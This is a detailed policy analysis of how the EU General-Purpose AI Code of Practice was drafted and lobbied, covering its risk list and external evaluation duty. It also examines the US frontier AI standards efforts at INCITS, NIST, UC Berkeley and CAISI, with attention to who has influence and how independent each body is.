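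Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, and Campos has described their leaders. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on model evaluations, chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi of the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford and Alexander Zacherl, who joined the UK's AI Security Institute early on. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera, who works on AI risk management in Germany, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the AI Security Institute. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy fellow at Stanford, chaired the group on company governance, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford.

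Going by these descriptions, none of the nine worked for a frontier developer. Several came from organisations that study severe risks from advanced AI, and one of these, GovAI, has since become a subcontractor on the AI Office's CBRN contract.

The drafters were more independent of industry than of the Commission. The AI Office appointed them, gave them legal advice and supplied the proposal on which they were to base the list of systemic risks. It also added its own box to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), suggesting that parts of that list might belong in Commission guidelines instead.

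The AI Office also planned to hire a contractor for logistics, and the consultancy Technopolis has said that it helped to prepare the Code. The call's examples of logistics include "consolidating inputs", and whoever summarises several hundred submissions affects which arguments busy chairs notice. The call includes no independence rule for the contractor, although the contract may have contained one.

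### How comments reached the text

The plenary, an online assembly that discussed the drafts, opened on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. Academics could join from any country. Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU, and civil society groups had to be present in the EU and represent a wider group of affected people. The AI Office encouraged organisations that represented only themselves to work through a larger body. A small charity might therefore have to go through an umbrella group, while each eligible model provider had its own seat.

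| Stage | Published | Written comments |
|---|---|---|
| Opening consultation | July 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 354, due by 28 November |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 336, due by 15 January |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Due by 30 March |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | No further round |

Participants could speak at working group meetings, answer the chairs' polls there, and comment in writing. They commented on the first draft measure by measure, using the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). The chairs then had three weeks to produce the second draft. Reading the 354 comments at twenty minutes each would have taken one person about three full working weeks. The chairs could divide the reading, but they warned that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet".

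In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage called the schedule "insane" but thought the feedback process was working reasonably well, because successive drafts had become more specific and corrected excesses in both directions. The chairs published the final Code about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, which left providers 23 days before their new duties began.

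Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. According to the European Commission's page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was released, and the fourth round was due in late March 2025. The AI Office promised to share the minutes with everyone in the plenary. The minutes of the workshops on the first draft seem to have come late, because the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) still said they would be shared in the future, although the chairs had by then already used what providers told them.

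The chairs met separately with national governments through the AI Board, on which all 27 member states sit, and presented their work to a group in the European Parliament. The public could read each draft but could not see who had asked for what, because the chairs summarised comments by type of participant without naming anyone.

Nobody voted on the text, and the chairs had a great deal of discretion because they had to reflect the submissions "as far as possible" while also putting the law into practice convincingly. But the Code could become worthless if the Commission and the AI Board found it inadequate or if providers declined to sign it. A human rights group that disliked the Code could only object. The chairs therefore had a practical reason to give providers' comments more weight, even if they read every comment with the same care.

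### Two safety provisions, draft by draft

The list of systemic risks and the duty to use external evaluators both changed several times. Every signatory must assess the listed risks, whatever it thinks of its own model, and the evaluation duty determines whether anyone outside the company tests the model for those risks before release.

| Version | Risks on the compulsory list | External evaluation before release |
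|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent expert testing |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Only if the provider cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond those already on the market, or lacks the expertise to assess it |
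| Third draft | Included harmful manipulation; discrimination had probably gone | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final Code | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Required unless the model is similar to a safe earlier one, or a search finds no qualified evaluator |

### The list of risks

In the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the chairs listed six systemic risks and asked participants which others to add. A month later the list had five, because automated AI research had become part of "loss of human oversight". This change fits the chairs' explanation that a model's capabilities are not risks in themselves, though they did not mention automated AI research specifically.

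The second draft also added a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration", including major accidents and invasions of privacy. The chairs said they wanted to mark the main risks clearly while leaving companies flexibility to identify others. They published the criteria behind their choices, such as whether a risk is specific to highly capable models and whether a model's developer can assess it, but did not say whether anyone had asked for the split.

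The second draft of the Code, in December 2024, kept discrimination on the list of risks that providers had to assess. Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in a European Policy Centre brief, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, that this draft made it optional, but they seem to have the date wrong. The outcry came after the third draft, in March 2025. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission, complaining that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary" (Agence Europe, *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also objected that the draft covered a narrower range of risks.

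The legal argument for dropping discrimination is that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a simple program that sorts job applications can reject people unfairly without such capabilities. In their closing statement, the safety chairs urged the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". In their second draft, however, they had warned that a general-purpose model could pass the same illegal bias on to many products built on it. If ten thousand employers used one model, they might all repeat the same error, on a scale that no separate hiring program could reach.

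The final text of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, lists four specified risks, and discrimination is not among them. Signatories must also list other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include "non-discrimination". A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it.

This gives the seven parliamentarians part of what they wanted. Torchio and Goodger go too far when they write that the final Code no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, since four still count automatically and the rest depend on the company's analysis. The final text comes with no explanation of the change. The letter may have caused it, but the only evidence is that the change came afterwards and went in the direction requested in the letter.

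The clearest failed request came from Microsoft, whose *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) recommended taking harmful manipulation off the compulsory list. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mostly on how someone builds a model into a product, which makes it hard to measure in the model alone, and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques elsewhere. *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from the open-model host Hugging Face, similarly objected that two of the "most problematic" categories remained.

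The final Code kept harmful manipulation but defined it more narrowly than the first draft, which had included lost trust in the media and the "oversimplification of knowledge". The final definition covers strategic attempts to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. The narrowing began in December 2024, months before Microsoft's paper on the third draft, so that paper cannot have started it.

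### The duty to use external evaluators

The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", by the AI Office or other appropriate evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted at the time that the AI Act contains no such duty. The chairs seemed unsure how far to go, and asked when outside testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive and who would be qualified to do it.

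The next change is the best documented in the Code's history. The chairs called their second-draft wording on outside testing a "direct response" to comments from several groups, some of which wanted a stricter duty and others none. Providers had said that there were few competent evaluators, that the work could be needlessly burdensome, and that the measure might become a system of official approval before release. Other participants insisted on compulsory outside testing.

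To meet the providers' concerns, the chairs limited the duty to two cases. A company needed outside assessors if it could not show that its model posed no more risk than models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. It could reject the assessors' conclusions as long as it recorded the disagreement, and it would send the results to the AI Office only when it released the model. Supporters of the duty kept it in some form, and both sides got criteria for who could act as an assessor.

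In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* (2025), Microsoft still objected to giving outside evaluators compute budgets, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access to models, which it said went far beyond existing practice. It preferred arrangements such as bug bounties, in which a company pays people who find and report faults.

The chairs then moved the other way in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which made external assessment the default, with an exception for models that count as sufficiently safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute disliked the draft's shorter list of risks but noted that providers would find it harder to opt out of external assessment. Much of industry had asked for the opposite, so the change is good evidence that providers did not simply get their way.

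Both sides argued their case again before the final version. On 20 March 2025, in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder (of the think tank Interface) and Oueslati (of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit) proposed allowing an exemption from external assessment only when a four-week search had found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to companies writing and grading their own exams, and asked why syringes and boilers need outside assessment in the EU if AI models do not. In April, Microsoft asked the drafters to encourage external assessment without requiring it.

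The final chapter keeps the duty but exempts a signatory that cannot find an evaluator if it began looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks). The match with Soder and Oueslati's proposal is striking but doesn't prove that the exemption came from them. The second draft already exempted companies that had searched in good faith, and four weeks is an unsurprising length for a public call. They also did not get everything they wanted, because the Code has a second exemption.

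That exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a developer's existing model solves 40% of the tasks on a good test of hacking skill. The developer could skip external evaluation for cyber risk if a new model solves 39%, poses no new kind of danger and has safeguards at least as good, but not if it solves 60%. Companies usually release a new model because it is more capable, so Torchio and Goodger expect outside evaluation to become normal in practice.

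The weak point is the choice of reference model. A company can use any model released before the Code's publication if it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, even if no outsider has evaluated it. A company could therefore compare a new model with an old one that only its own staff had tested, without an outside evaluation of either.

The final chapter also gives less detail on evaluators' independence than the second draft, which called for evaluators to have conflict-of-interest policies and contractual safeguards for their impartiality. The final chapter still calls them "independent", but its list of qualifications covers only expertise, information security and confidentiality. However, companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep private tests confidential.

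### Changes nobody explained

The chairs' later silence is noticeable because they gave so many useful explanations with the second draft in December 2024. For example, the first draft had required a company's safety report to the AI Office to match what its managers used to decide on a release. Some respondents warned that company lawyers might then make staff seek approval before researching a risk at all. The chairs agreed, removed the requirement and gave that reason.

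Other changes match a request, but the request may not have caused them. The second draft contained numerical targets, including one for giving outside researchers access to released models within 30 days. Microsoft wanted the targets to be simpler and more flexible, and objected to specifying a share of engineering hours. By March, all the targets were gone. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting duties instead, but this doesn't show who wanted the targets removed.

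Likewise, Microsoft asked the drafters to drop the requirement for a separate adequacy assessment before each new model finished training, and to move the useful parts elsewhere in the Code. The final version has no such assessment. Twelve European digital associations had also complained about the reporting burden, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, and the chairs were already trying to shorten the text. Any of these could explain the change.

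The loss of protections for whistleblowers is harder to attribute to the drafters' preferences. The second draft spelled out employers' main duties under EU whistleblower law because several groups of participants had asked for this. In the third draft, signatories still promised not to retaliate against workers who took concerns to the AI Office. The final text has no separate commitment on whistleblowing, only a measure on healthy risk culture and a reminder that the existing law applies.

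In the statement accompanying the final chapter, the chairs called whistleblower protection a gap in the law and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. They also mentioned "challenging legal constraints" on their work. They apparently still cared about the subject but could not, or thought they could not, deal with it properly in the Code. They did not say whether that limit came from the AI Office's lawyers, companies threatening not to sign, or their own reading of the Act.

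### Complaints about access and legality

Civil society's main complaint about the process was that companies had better access. Torchio and Goodger cite an April 2025 report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which criticised the provider workshops and industry's meetings with the Commission. The Commission defended the workshops on the grounds that providers are the Code's main addressees and have to carry it out. That is a good reason to consult them in detail, but a weaker one for meeting them before the first draft or showing other participants the minutes only after the next draft. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models, but only in the last drafting round.

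Companies could also go through national governments. The German Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025) records that Microsoft sent the economy ministry its paper on the second draft on 10 February and its paper on the third draft on 8 April. Both dates were after the deadlines for written comments. Germany sits on the AI Board, which met the chairs and would later help to judge the Code. This kind of lobbying is ordinary and legal, and outsiders can follow it here only because Germany requires companies to file their papers. A consumer group could also have written to the ministry, but few can do that in many capitals at once.

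People in the working groups also said that the Commission became noticeably less open around the third draft. The comment period closed on 30 March, and the final text appeared 102 days later. The whistleblower commitment disappeared in that time, without another public draft. Torchio and Goodger still think the Commission mostly handled the process skilfully. That seems fair for the first three drafts, but the public had much less information about the final stage.

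Industry's main complaint was that the text went beyond the law, and the best example was external evaluation. Recital 114, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, allows for internal or external testing as appropriate, and Microsoft read this as leaving the choice to the provider. The chairs wrote in their second draft that limiting the duty to evaluate externally to specified cases matched their own reading of the recital.

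Microsoft's reading is the more natural one, since "internal or external" does not sound like a requirement for both. The chairs could fairly answer that external testing is the appropriate kind when a model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could. A company that disagrees may also decline to sign the Code, but the uncertainty of proving compliance another way puts some pressure on it to sign.

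The Trump administration tried to influence the discussions and backed companies that opposed strict rules, Torchio and Goodger report. In late May 2025 the press reported that the Commission might pause the AI Act, though it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only in case the technical standards ran into trouble. The Code came out in July with the external evaluation duty in place. The European Parliament's criticism went beyond fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align* reports that Brando Benifei, who helped to lead the Parliament's monitoring of the Code, had "serious concerns" in February about how much providers would disclose of their training data.

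Industry's position softened slightly at the end of the drafting process. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, found the final text more flexible and better aligned with the Act but still wanted a different timetable, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

### Who signed and how enforcement uses the Code

The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate for showing compliance with the Act. By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Mistral AI and Microsoft. Microsoft had therefore accepted the external evaluation duty and the manipulation category that it had argued against a year earlier.

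Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show in some other way that it complies on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, have not signed either. The Act still applies to all these companies if they place models on the EU market.

The AI Office promised signatories a grace period of one year from August 2025, and more lenience in later proceedings and fines. The grace period made little difference, because the Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026 anyway. The promise of lenience matters more now that it can. For signatories, supervision mainly means checking whether they do what the Code says, for instance whether a company that skipped external evaluation really searched for an evaluator. The drafts contained a warning that following the Code would not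 be conclusive evidence of compliance.

The outside experts have no formal part in this stage. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently, and the Commission publishes its own guidance, such as the 2026 document on allocating responsibility for risk. The taskforce and this guidance will determine what much of the Code's vaguer language, including "adequately qualified" and "reasonable grounds", means in practice. Civil society groups could comment on three drafts of the Code but have no comparable way to contribute to the taskforce or the guidance.

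In their closing statement, the chairs said they had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They noted that the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years. Duties that a company the size of Google can manage might be excessive for the fiftieth company to pass it. The chairs asked the Commission to change the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest their classification. They also asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and a regular review of the chapter, perhaps every two years. The chairs were volunteers whose work had finished, and the Commission did not have to follow their recommendations.

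### The missing successor

The drafters described the Code as a bridge until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models takes over. In 2025 datenrecht.ch, a Swiss data law site, expected such standards from August 2027.

That date now looks unachievable because the Commission had not requested the standards by October 2026. EN 18286, the quickest of the standards for high-risk systems, took about 41 months from request to citation. At the same speed, a standard requested in January 2027 would take effect in mid-2030. The review of the Code that Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027 is therefore likely to have an effect before any standard does. They want that review to restore the whistleblower protections and to have companies send interim safety reports before a model's release.

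A recital in the final chapter also allows signatories to rely on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions of this ...". If SC 42 finishes its standard on testing language models, a company could use it to meet part of the Code. The AI Office would still have to decide how much of the Code the standard covers, and the recital includes no procedure for deciding this.

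## Outside advice in United States standards for frontier AI

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), an American standards developer, has started work on a standard for frontier models, while Europe is still waiting for the Commission to request one. The INCITS project, numbered 594202x, is called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced it on 16 June and invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. The framework is meant to cover the whole process of managing risk from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including the risk that someone uses one to create a biological or advanced cyber threat.

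ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is a private body that accredits standards developers such as INCITS. The INCITS committee on AI also represents the United States in SC 42, so it acts as a mirror committee. If the committee finishes the framework, it could submit it as an American proposal for an international standard, which JTC 21 could later adopt. The framework would be voluntary for companies, although state laws on frontier AI have begun to refer to national and international standards.

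Outside experts in the United States can also publish their own guidance, as a group at UC Berkeley has done, or advise the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that drafts guidance and proposals for standards.

### Who can join the INCITS project

ANSI did not say who proposed the project or when a draft would appear. In June 2026 INCITS was still recruiting people to write it.

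INCITS's rules for another committee, on digital product passports, suggest what joining the AI committee involves. According to *DPP Membership*, applicants must have a direct and material interest in the work, choose between voting and observer membership, and declare which interest group they belong to. *DPP Membership Fees* lists a fee of $8,500 for a government body or a company with revenue above $10 million, $5,000 for a smaller company or a trade union, and $2,500 for a university, consumer group or charity. Any organisation can apply for a waiver. The AI committee may charge different amounts.

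For most nonprofits, staff time would cost more than the fee. If a researcher who costs an employer $150,000 a year spends one day a week on the framework, that time costs the employer $30,000 a year, twelve times the charity rate. A large developer can treat the same time as part of its compliance budget.

ANSI's general rules for the developers it accredits require the body that approves a standard to have a balance of interests. By tradition, no interest group should have a majority of the members, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. It is unclear which limit INCITS applies to a framework about biological and cyber threats. Balance also depends on how INCITS defines the interest groups. Its product passport committee puts all of industry and commerce in one category, so a tractor maker that buys AI would count as the same interest as a company that sells it. A committee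 that put buyers and sellers in separate categories could include far more companies and still be balanced.

Companies hold all four of the AI committee's main posts. INCITS's *AI* lists a chair from CertientAI, a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. An older INCITS membership list has at least 42 names, at least 25 of them companies. It also includes five federal agencies, two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports research on severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among those names, though either may have joined since.

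The American committee is more open than JTC 21 about affiliations. Anyone can look up its officers' employers, and INCITS has published the names of member organisations, whereas the campaigners in Brussels had to search LinkedIn. But a list of organisations does not show which clients a consultancy such as Accenture is working for, so undeclared clients are a problem here too.

### The chair and the Frontier Model Forum

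Rohit Israni chairs the AI committee and is the founder and chief executive of CertientAI. According to SMPTE's *Rohit Israni*, a conference biography, he previously ran partnership programmes at Intel and is SC 42's liaison with the OECD and ML Commons, which develops AI benchmarks. With that background, he should know how to get competing companies to agree on a text.

Israni's two roles could still conflict. A company that helps others comply with AI standards would gain from a demanding framework, while one that builds or sells AI might prefer a less demanding one. The chair has no special authority over the content but runs the meetings, and so usually decides when an objection has been discussed enough. ANSI named Israni's company alongside his comments on the project, so that affiliation is public. A list of the company's clients would let other members judge whether it has a stake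 in a particular clause.

The Frontier Model Forum has been the most visible supporter of the project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) calls it an "industry-supported non-profit" that draws on its member firms' expertise to develop best practice. In its announcement, ANSI quoted only Israni and the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole. Meserole was also due to moderate a session about the framework at ANSI's summit in Denver that July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and Berkeley.

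The Forum had sought something similar before INCITS announced its project in June 2026. In September 2025 it asked NIST to add separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI to a planned testing standard, and to send the result to SC 42. At a panel in India the following February, recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Meserole said that best practices developed for frontier AI now needed to "graduate into actual formal standards". The Forum may well have proposed the INCITS project, but one of the companies on the committee could equally have done so.

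Developers have practical reasons to want a formal standard. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the same panel that regulators had referred to standards that did not yet exist, and that the company, which had not invested heavily in standards before, now needed them for compliance. Meserole argued that standards solve a collective-action problem. A developer that spends three months testing a model for biological risks loses time to a rival that spends two weeks, so a careful developer benefits if everyone has to do the same tests. This is a good argument for having a standard, but it doesn't settle how strict the standard should be, because companies that all prefer two weeks of testing could agree on that instead.

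The Forum has also published technical reports on risk thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and outside assessment, and recommended that NIST draw on them. Because it already has this text, the Forum could set the starting point for drafting, as companies can in European drafting. Members of the INCITS project who want a different starting point will need to propose one early.

The word "unique" in the project's title may become a point of dispute. The Forum says that risks brought by frontier models led developers to invent a new instrument, the company safety framework. But participants at the Denver summit concluded that assessing frontier AI risk builds on decades of existing practice, according to ANSI (2026). If the project starts from the company frameworks, the limits will probably remain descriptions of dangerous capabilities, while older practice would tie them to the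 likelihood and severity of harm.

### The Berkeley profile

Barrett, Newman and other academics at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote guidance for developers of general-purpose models, with practices for identifying, analysing and reducing risk. They did not need a committee's approval. The guidance is a "profile", which adapts a general framework to a particular use. It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, and an ISO and IEC standard on AI risk.

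NIST's framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Berkeley researchers added guidance under each for developers of very capable models. Under governance, developers should take responsibility for the risks they can handle better than the companies using their models. Mapping includes listing foreseeable misuses, considering whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and setting limits on unacceptable risk. Measuring includes red-teaming and tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. Managing includes using all of this to decide whether to go ahead with each major stage of development or release.

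The last step makes the profile more demanding than a list of tests. Suppose a developer sets a limit on how much its next model may help someone with a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a test halfway through training suggests that the model is already close to that limit. Under the profile, the developer should reconsider whether to continue before the model is finished. The profile lets the developer choose the limit, as the European risk management draft does.

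The researchers circulated drafts for comment, then published the first full version in November 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. They also tested draft guidance on four models, GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, using public information. This was a sensible check on whether the guidance was workable, but it could not show whether a developer had failed to do the work or had done it without disclosing it.

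The clearest example of someone using the profile is the AI Standards Lab's plan to adapt parts of it for JTC 21. The profile's influence in Washington is harder to establish. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, eight months after Berkeley's first version. Both profiles adapt the same framework, so some overlap would be likely even if nobody at NIST had read the Berkeley text. The invitation to the Denver session shows that people working on the INCITS framework think the centre is worth hearing from, but not that they have adopted its advice.

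### NIST's consortium

NIST gets much of its outside advice through a consortium that it announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In May 2026, when the consortium had more than 280 members from industry, universities and nonprofits, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited more to join. By July it had about 200 new applicants, according to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, a presentation by the head of NIST's AI standards division (Schlenoff, 2026).

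The consortium has dropped "safety" from its name and now concentrates on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI products. It has six task groups. One helps to draft a testing standard, and another prepares templates for documenting models and data. A third, which NIST is restarting, deals with chemical and biological security, so experts on pathogens can still contribute.

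Applicants to the NIST consortium describe the expertise, data, models or products they would bring. NIST selects from the complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis, and members sign a research agreement with the agency. Members may also provide infrastructure or host meetings. A competent organisation can join easily, and NIST has not applied the test of independence that the European AI Office set for the chairs of the Code of Practice. That seems reasonable for a body that collects advice. It would be a weakness if NIST treated the consortium's view as neutral, because NIST promises the full list of activities only to members.

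### Comments and zero drafts

A "zero draft" is a detailed proposal that NIST writes before any standards committee has begun work on the subject. NIST announced the idea in March 2025 in response to complaints that standards take too long and that too few kinds of experts help write them. The agency publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft, collects more comments, and hands the result to a standards developer. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) describes a plan to submit that draft to the INCITS committee on AI.

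An outside expert can email comments, speak through the consortium or attend a listening session. Organisations can also offer to host a session, which could be a good way for a small nonprofit to gather several specialists who would never join a standards committee. NIST warns that the finished drafts are its own proposals and will probably change again once a standards developer takes them up. An expert who persuades NIST will therefore still need a seat at INCITS, or an ally who has one, to defend a clause afterwards.

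NIST itself pays the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, for membership in INCITS, which the council runs. In June, Govly (2026), a site that reposts government contract notices, carried NIST's plan to buy a one-year membership covering the AI committee and a place on the executive board.

Outsiders had their clearest effect at the start of the zero drafts project, when NIST offered four possible topics and asked which to pursue. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by Dunietz, the official who leads the work, shows that NIST went ahead with two, documentation and testing. It put aside the labelling of synthetic content and a common vocabulary for AI systems. NIST attributes the choice to the comments it received and a wish to avoid overlap with existing projects. It has not given the number of comments on each topic, so outsiders cannot tell whether the result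 was close.

In July 2025, NIST followed with an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*. The Frontier Model Forum replied on 12 September with detailed requests in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

The Forum, which represents AI developers, mainly argued that a general-purpose model is much harder to test than a narrow one. A program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a limited set of inputs and outputs, so its testers know what could go wrong, but nobody can list in advance everything a frontier model might do. The Forum therefore asked for an appendix on general-purpose models and for the standards to distinguish clearly between testing a model and testing the product built on it. It also wanted procedures for involving outside specialists such as virologists, ideally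 with laboratory experience, because AI researchers might not recognise a realistic threat.

The Forum's request that tests consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, needs more caution because the result depends on the baseline. Suppose 20% of volunteers complete a harmless laboratory exercise with an ordinary internet search, 30% with a rival's model, and 32% with a new model. The new model adds 12 percentage points compared with the search, but only 2 compared with the rival. If every developer uses the latest rival as its baseline, five releases could each add 2 points and look harmless, while the total risk rises by 10 points. The Forum's wording would permit either baseline, since it mentioned both other applications and non-AI tools. A standard that required a fixed non-AI baseline would reveal the cumulative increase.

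It is unclear how much of this NIST accepted. By late July 2026 the testing project's page still linked to the outline, and NIST described a general framework that would not focus on specific methods. Detailed guidance for frontier models would not fit well in such a framework. The Forum also wanted the work to reach SC 42, but this is little evidence of its influence, because NIST was already planning to use INCITS for the companion draft. The new INCITS project is a more promising place for the Forum's appendix.

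Business groups liked the process. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce on the same day as the Forum's comment, praised an inclusive method that could produce voluntary standards "grounded in industry expertise and practical implementation".

The documentation project has advanced further. Its 2025 outline was about sharing information between "AI stakeholders". The first full draft, which NIST released in July 2026, is about documents for the public and includes templates for describing models and datasets. This change in audience matters to people outside the industry because a supplier can tell a customer things in confidence that it would not publish. NIST had asked for comments between the outline and the draft, but it has not said that they caused the change. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation*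 (2026) gave 16 September as the deadline for comments on the draft.

The project is meant to speed up standards, but its first draft came about 16 months after the announcement, and the formal process has yet to begin. That time may prove worthwhile if it leaves INCITS with less to argue about.

In February 2026, NIST released a concept paper on how to identify AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and control what they may do. Schlenoff reported that NIST received more than 600 emails in reply, from banks, healthcare organisations, cloud companies, security firms and others. Many wanted NIST to build on existing protocols and to look at agents that work across several organisations or hand tasks to one another. As of July, NIST planned to publish a summary and then write a project description to refine the scope. The emails had given NIST problems to work on but had not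 yet changed any published text. A small team could easily overlook a short email from a specialist among so many.

Because NIST makes comments on the zero drafts part of the public record, researchers will be able to compare the Forum's requests with the next draft, clause by clause. The confidentiality rules at JTC 21 would prevent such a comparison. NIST may also acknowledge significant contributors.

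NIST keeps requesting comments on new drafts. In August 2026 it released a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations, with comments due by 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An academic who wanted to respond to both this and the documentation draft had two deadlines within three weeks, while the Frontier Model Forum has staff to handle such responses.

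### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, rather than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leads the agency's zero drafts. CAISI, which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, evaluates the capabilities of American and foreign models and helps to write security guidelines. It also works with the laboratory on standards for AI agents. Some researchers want government institutes like CAISI to take a larger part in international standards.

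CAISI could give standards writers valuable evidence, because developers have voluntarily shared information about their models with it. It also hires outside specialists, such as SecureBio. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, reports that CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

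The centre's leadership has also been unstable. The government hired and dismissed one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

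Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The AP report does not identify any finding that was altered.

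The halt in publication is the more immediate loss for people writing standards. Suppose CAISI finds that a common test of hacking skill misses half of what a model can do with better tools. The INCITS group would want to know that before adding the test to its framework. Without a published report, only CAISI's staff and perhaps the model's developer would know.

A law could make the centre more secure. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in statute and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Legal status and funding alone may not protect the centre's findings. A rule requiring it to publish evaluations within a set time, with security details removed, would help standards committees more directly.

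### Industry, academic and government drafting

| | INCITS framework | Berkeley profile | NIST zero drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Member organisations, many of them companies | University researchers and co-authors | Government staff, using outside comments |
| Information about models | Developers know their own; other members see what they choose to share | Mostly what developers publish | Comments and material from consortium members |
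| Main threat to independence | Companies help to decide their own duties | Reliance on research funders | Political priorities |
| Who approves the text | The standards developer's members | The authors | NIST, then a standards developer |

The argument for industry-led drafting is strongest for testing methods. Someone who has spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of an unreleased model knows which tests waste time, and a standard that ignores this knowledge will produce paperwork rather than useful tests. Companies are also more likely to follow a standard they helped write. At the panel in India, an audience member asked how governments could audit industry-led assurance when they lack the skills. Meserole answered that formal standards bodies are open and have legitimacy. Openness does help, but company engineers could still far outnumber outside experts, such as virologists,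 on an open committee.

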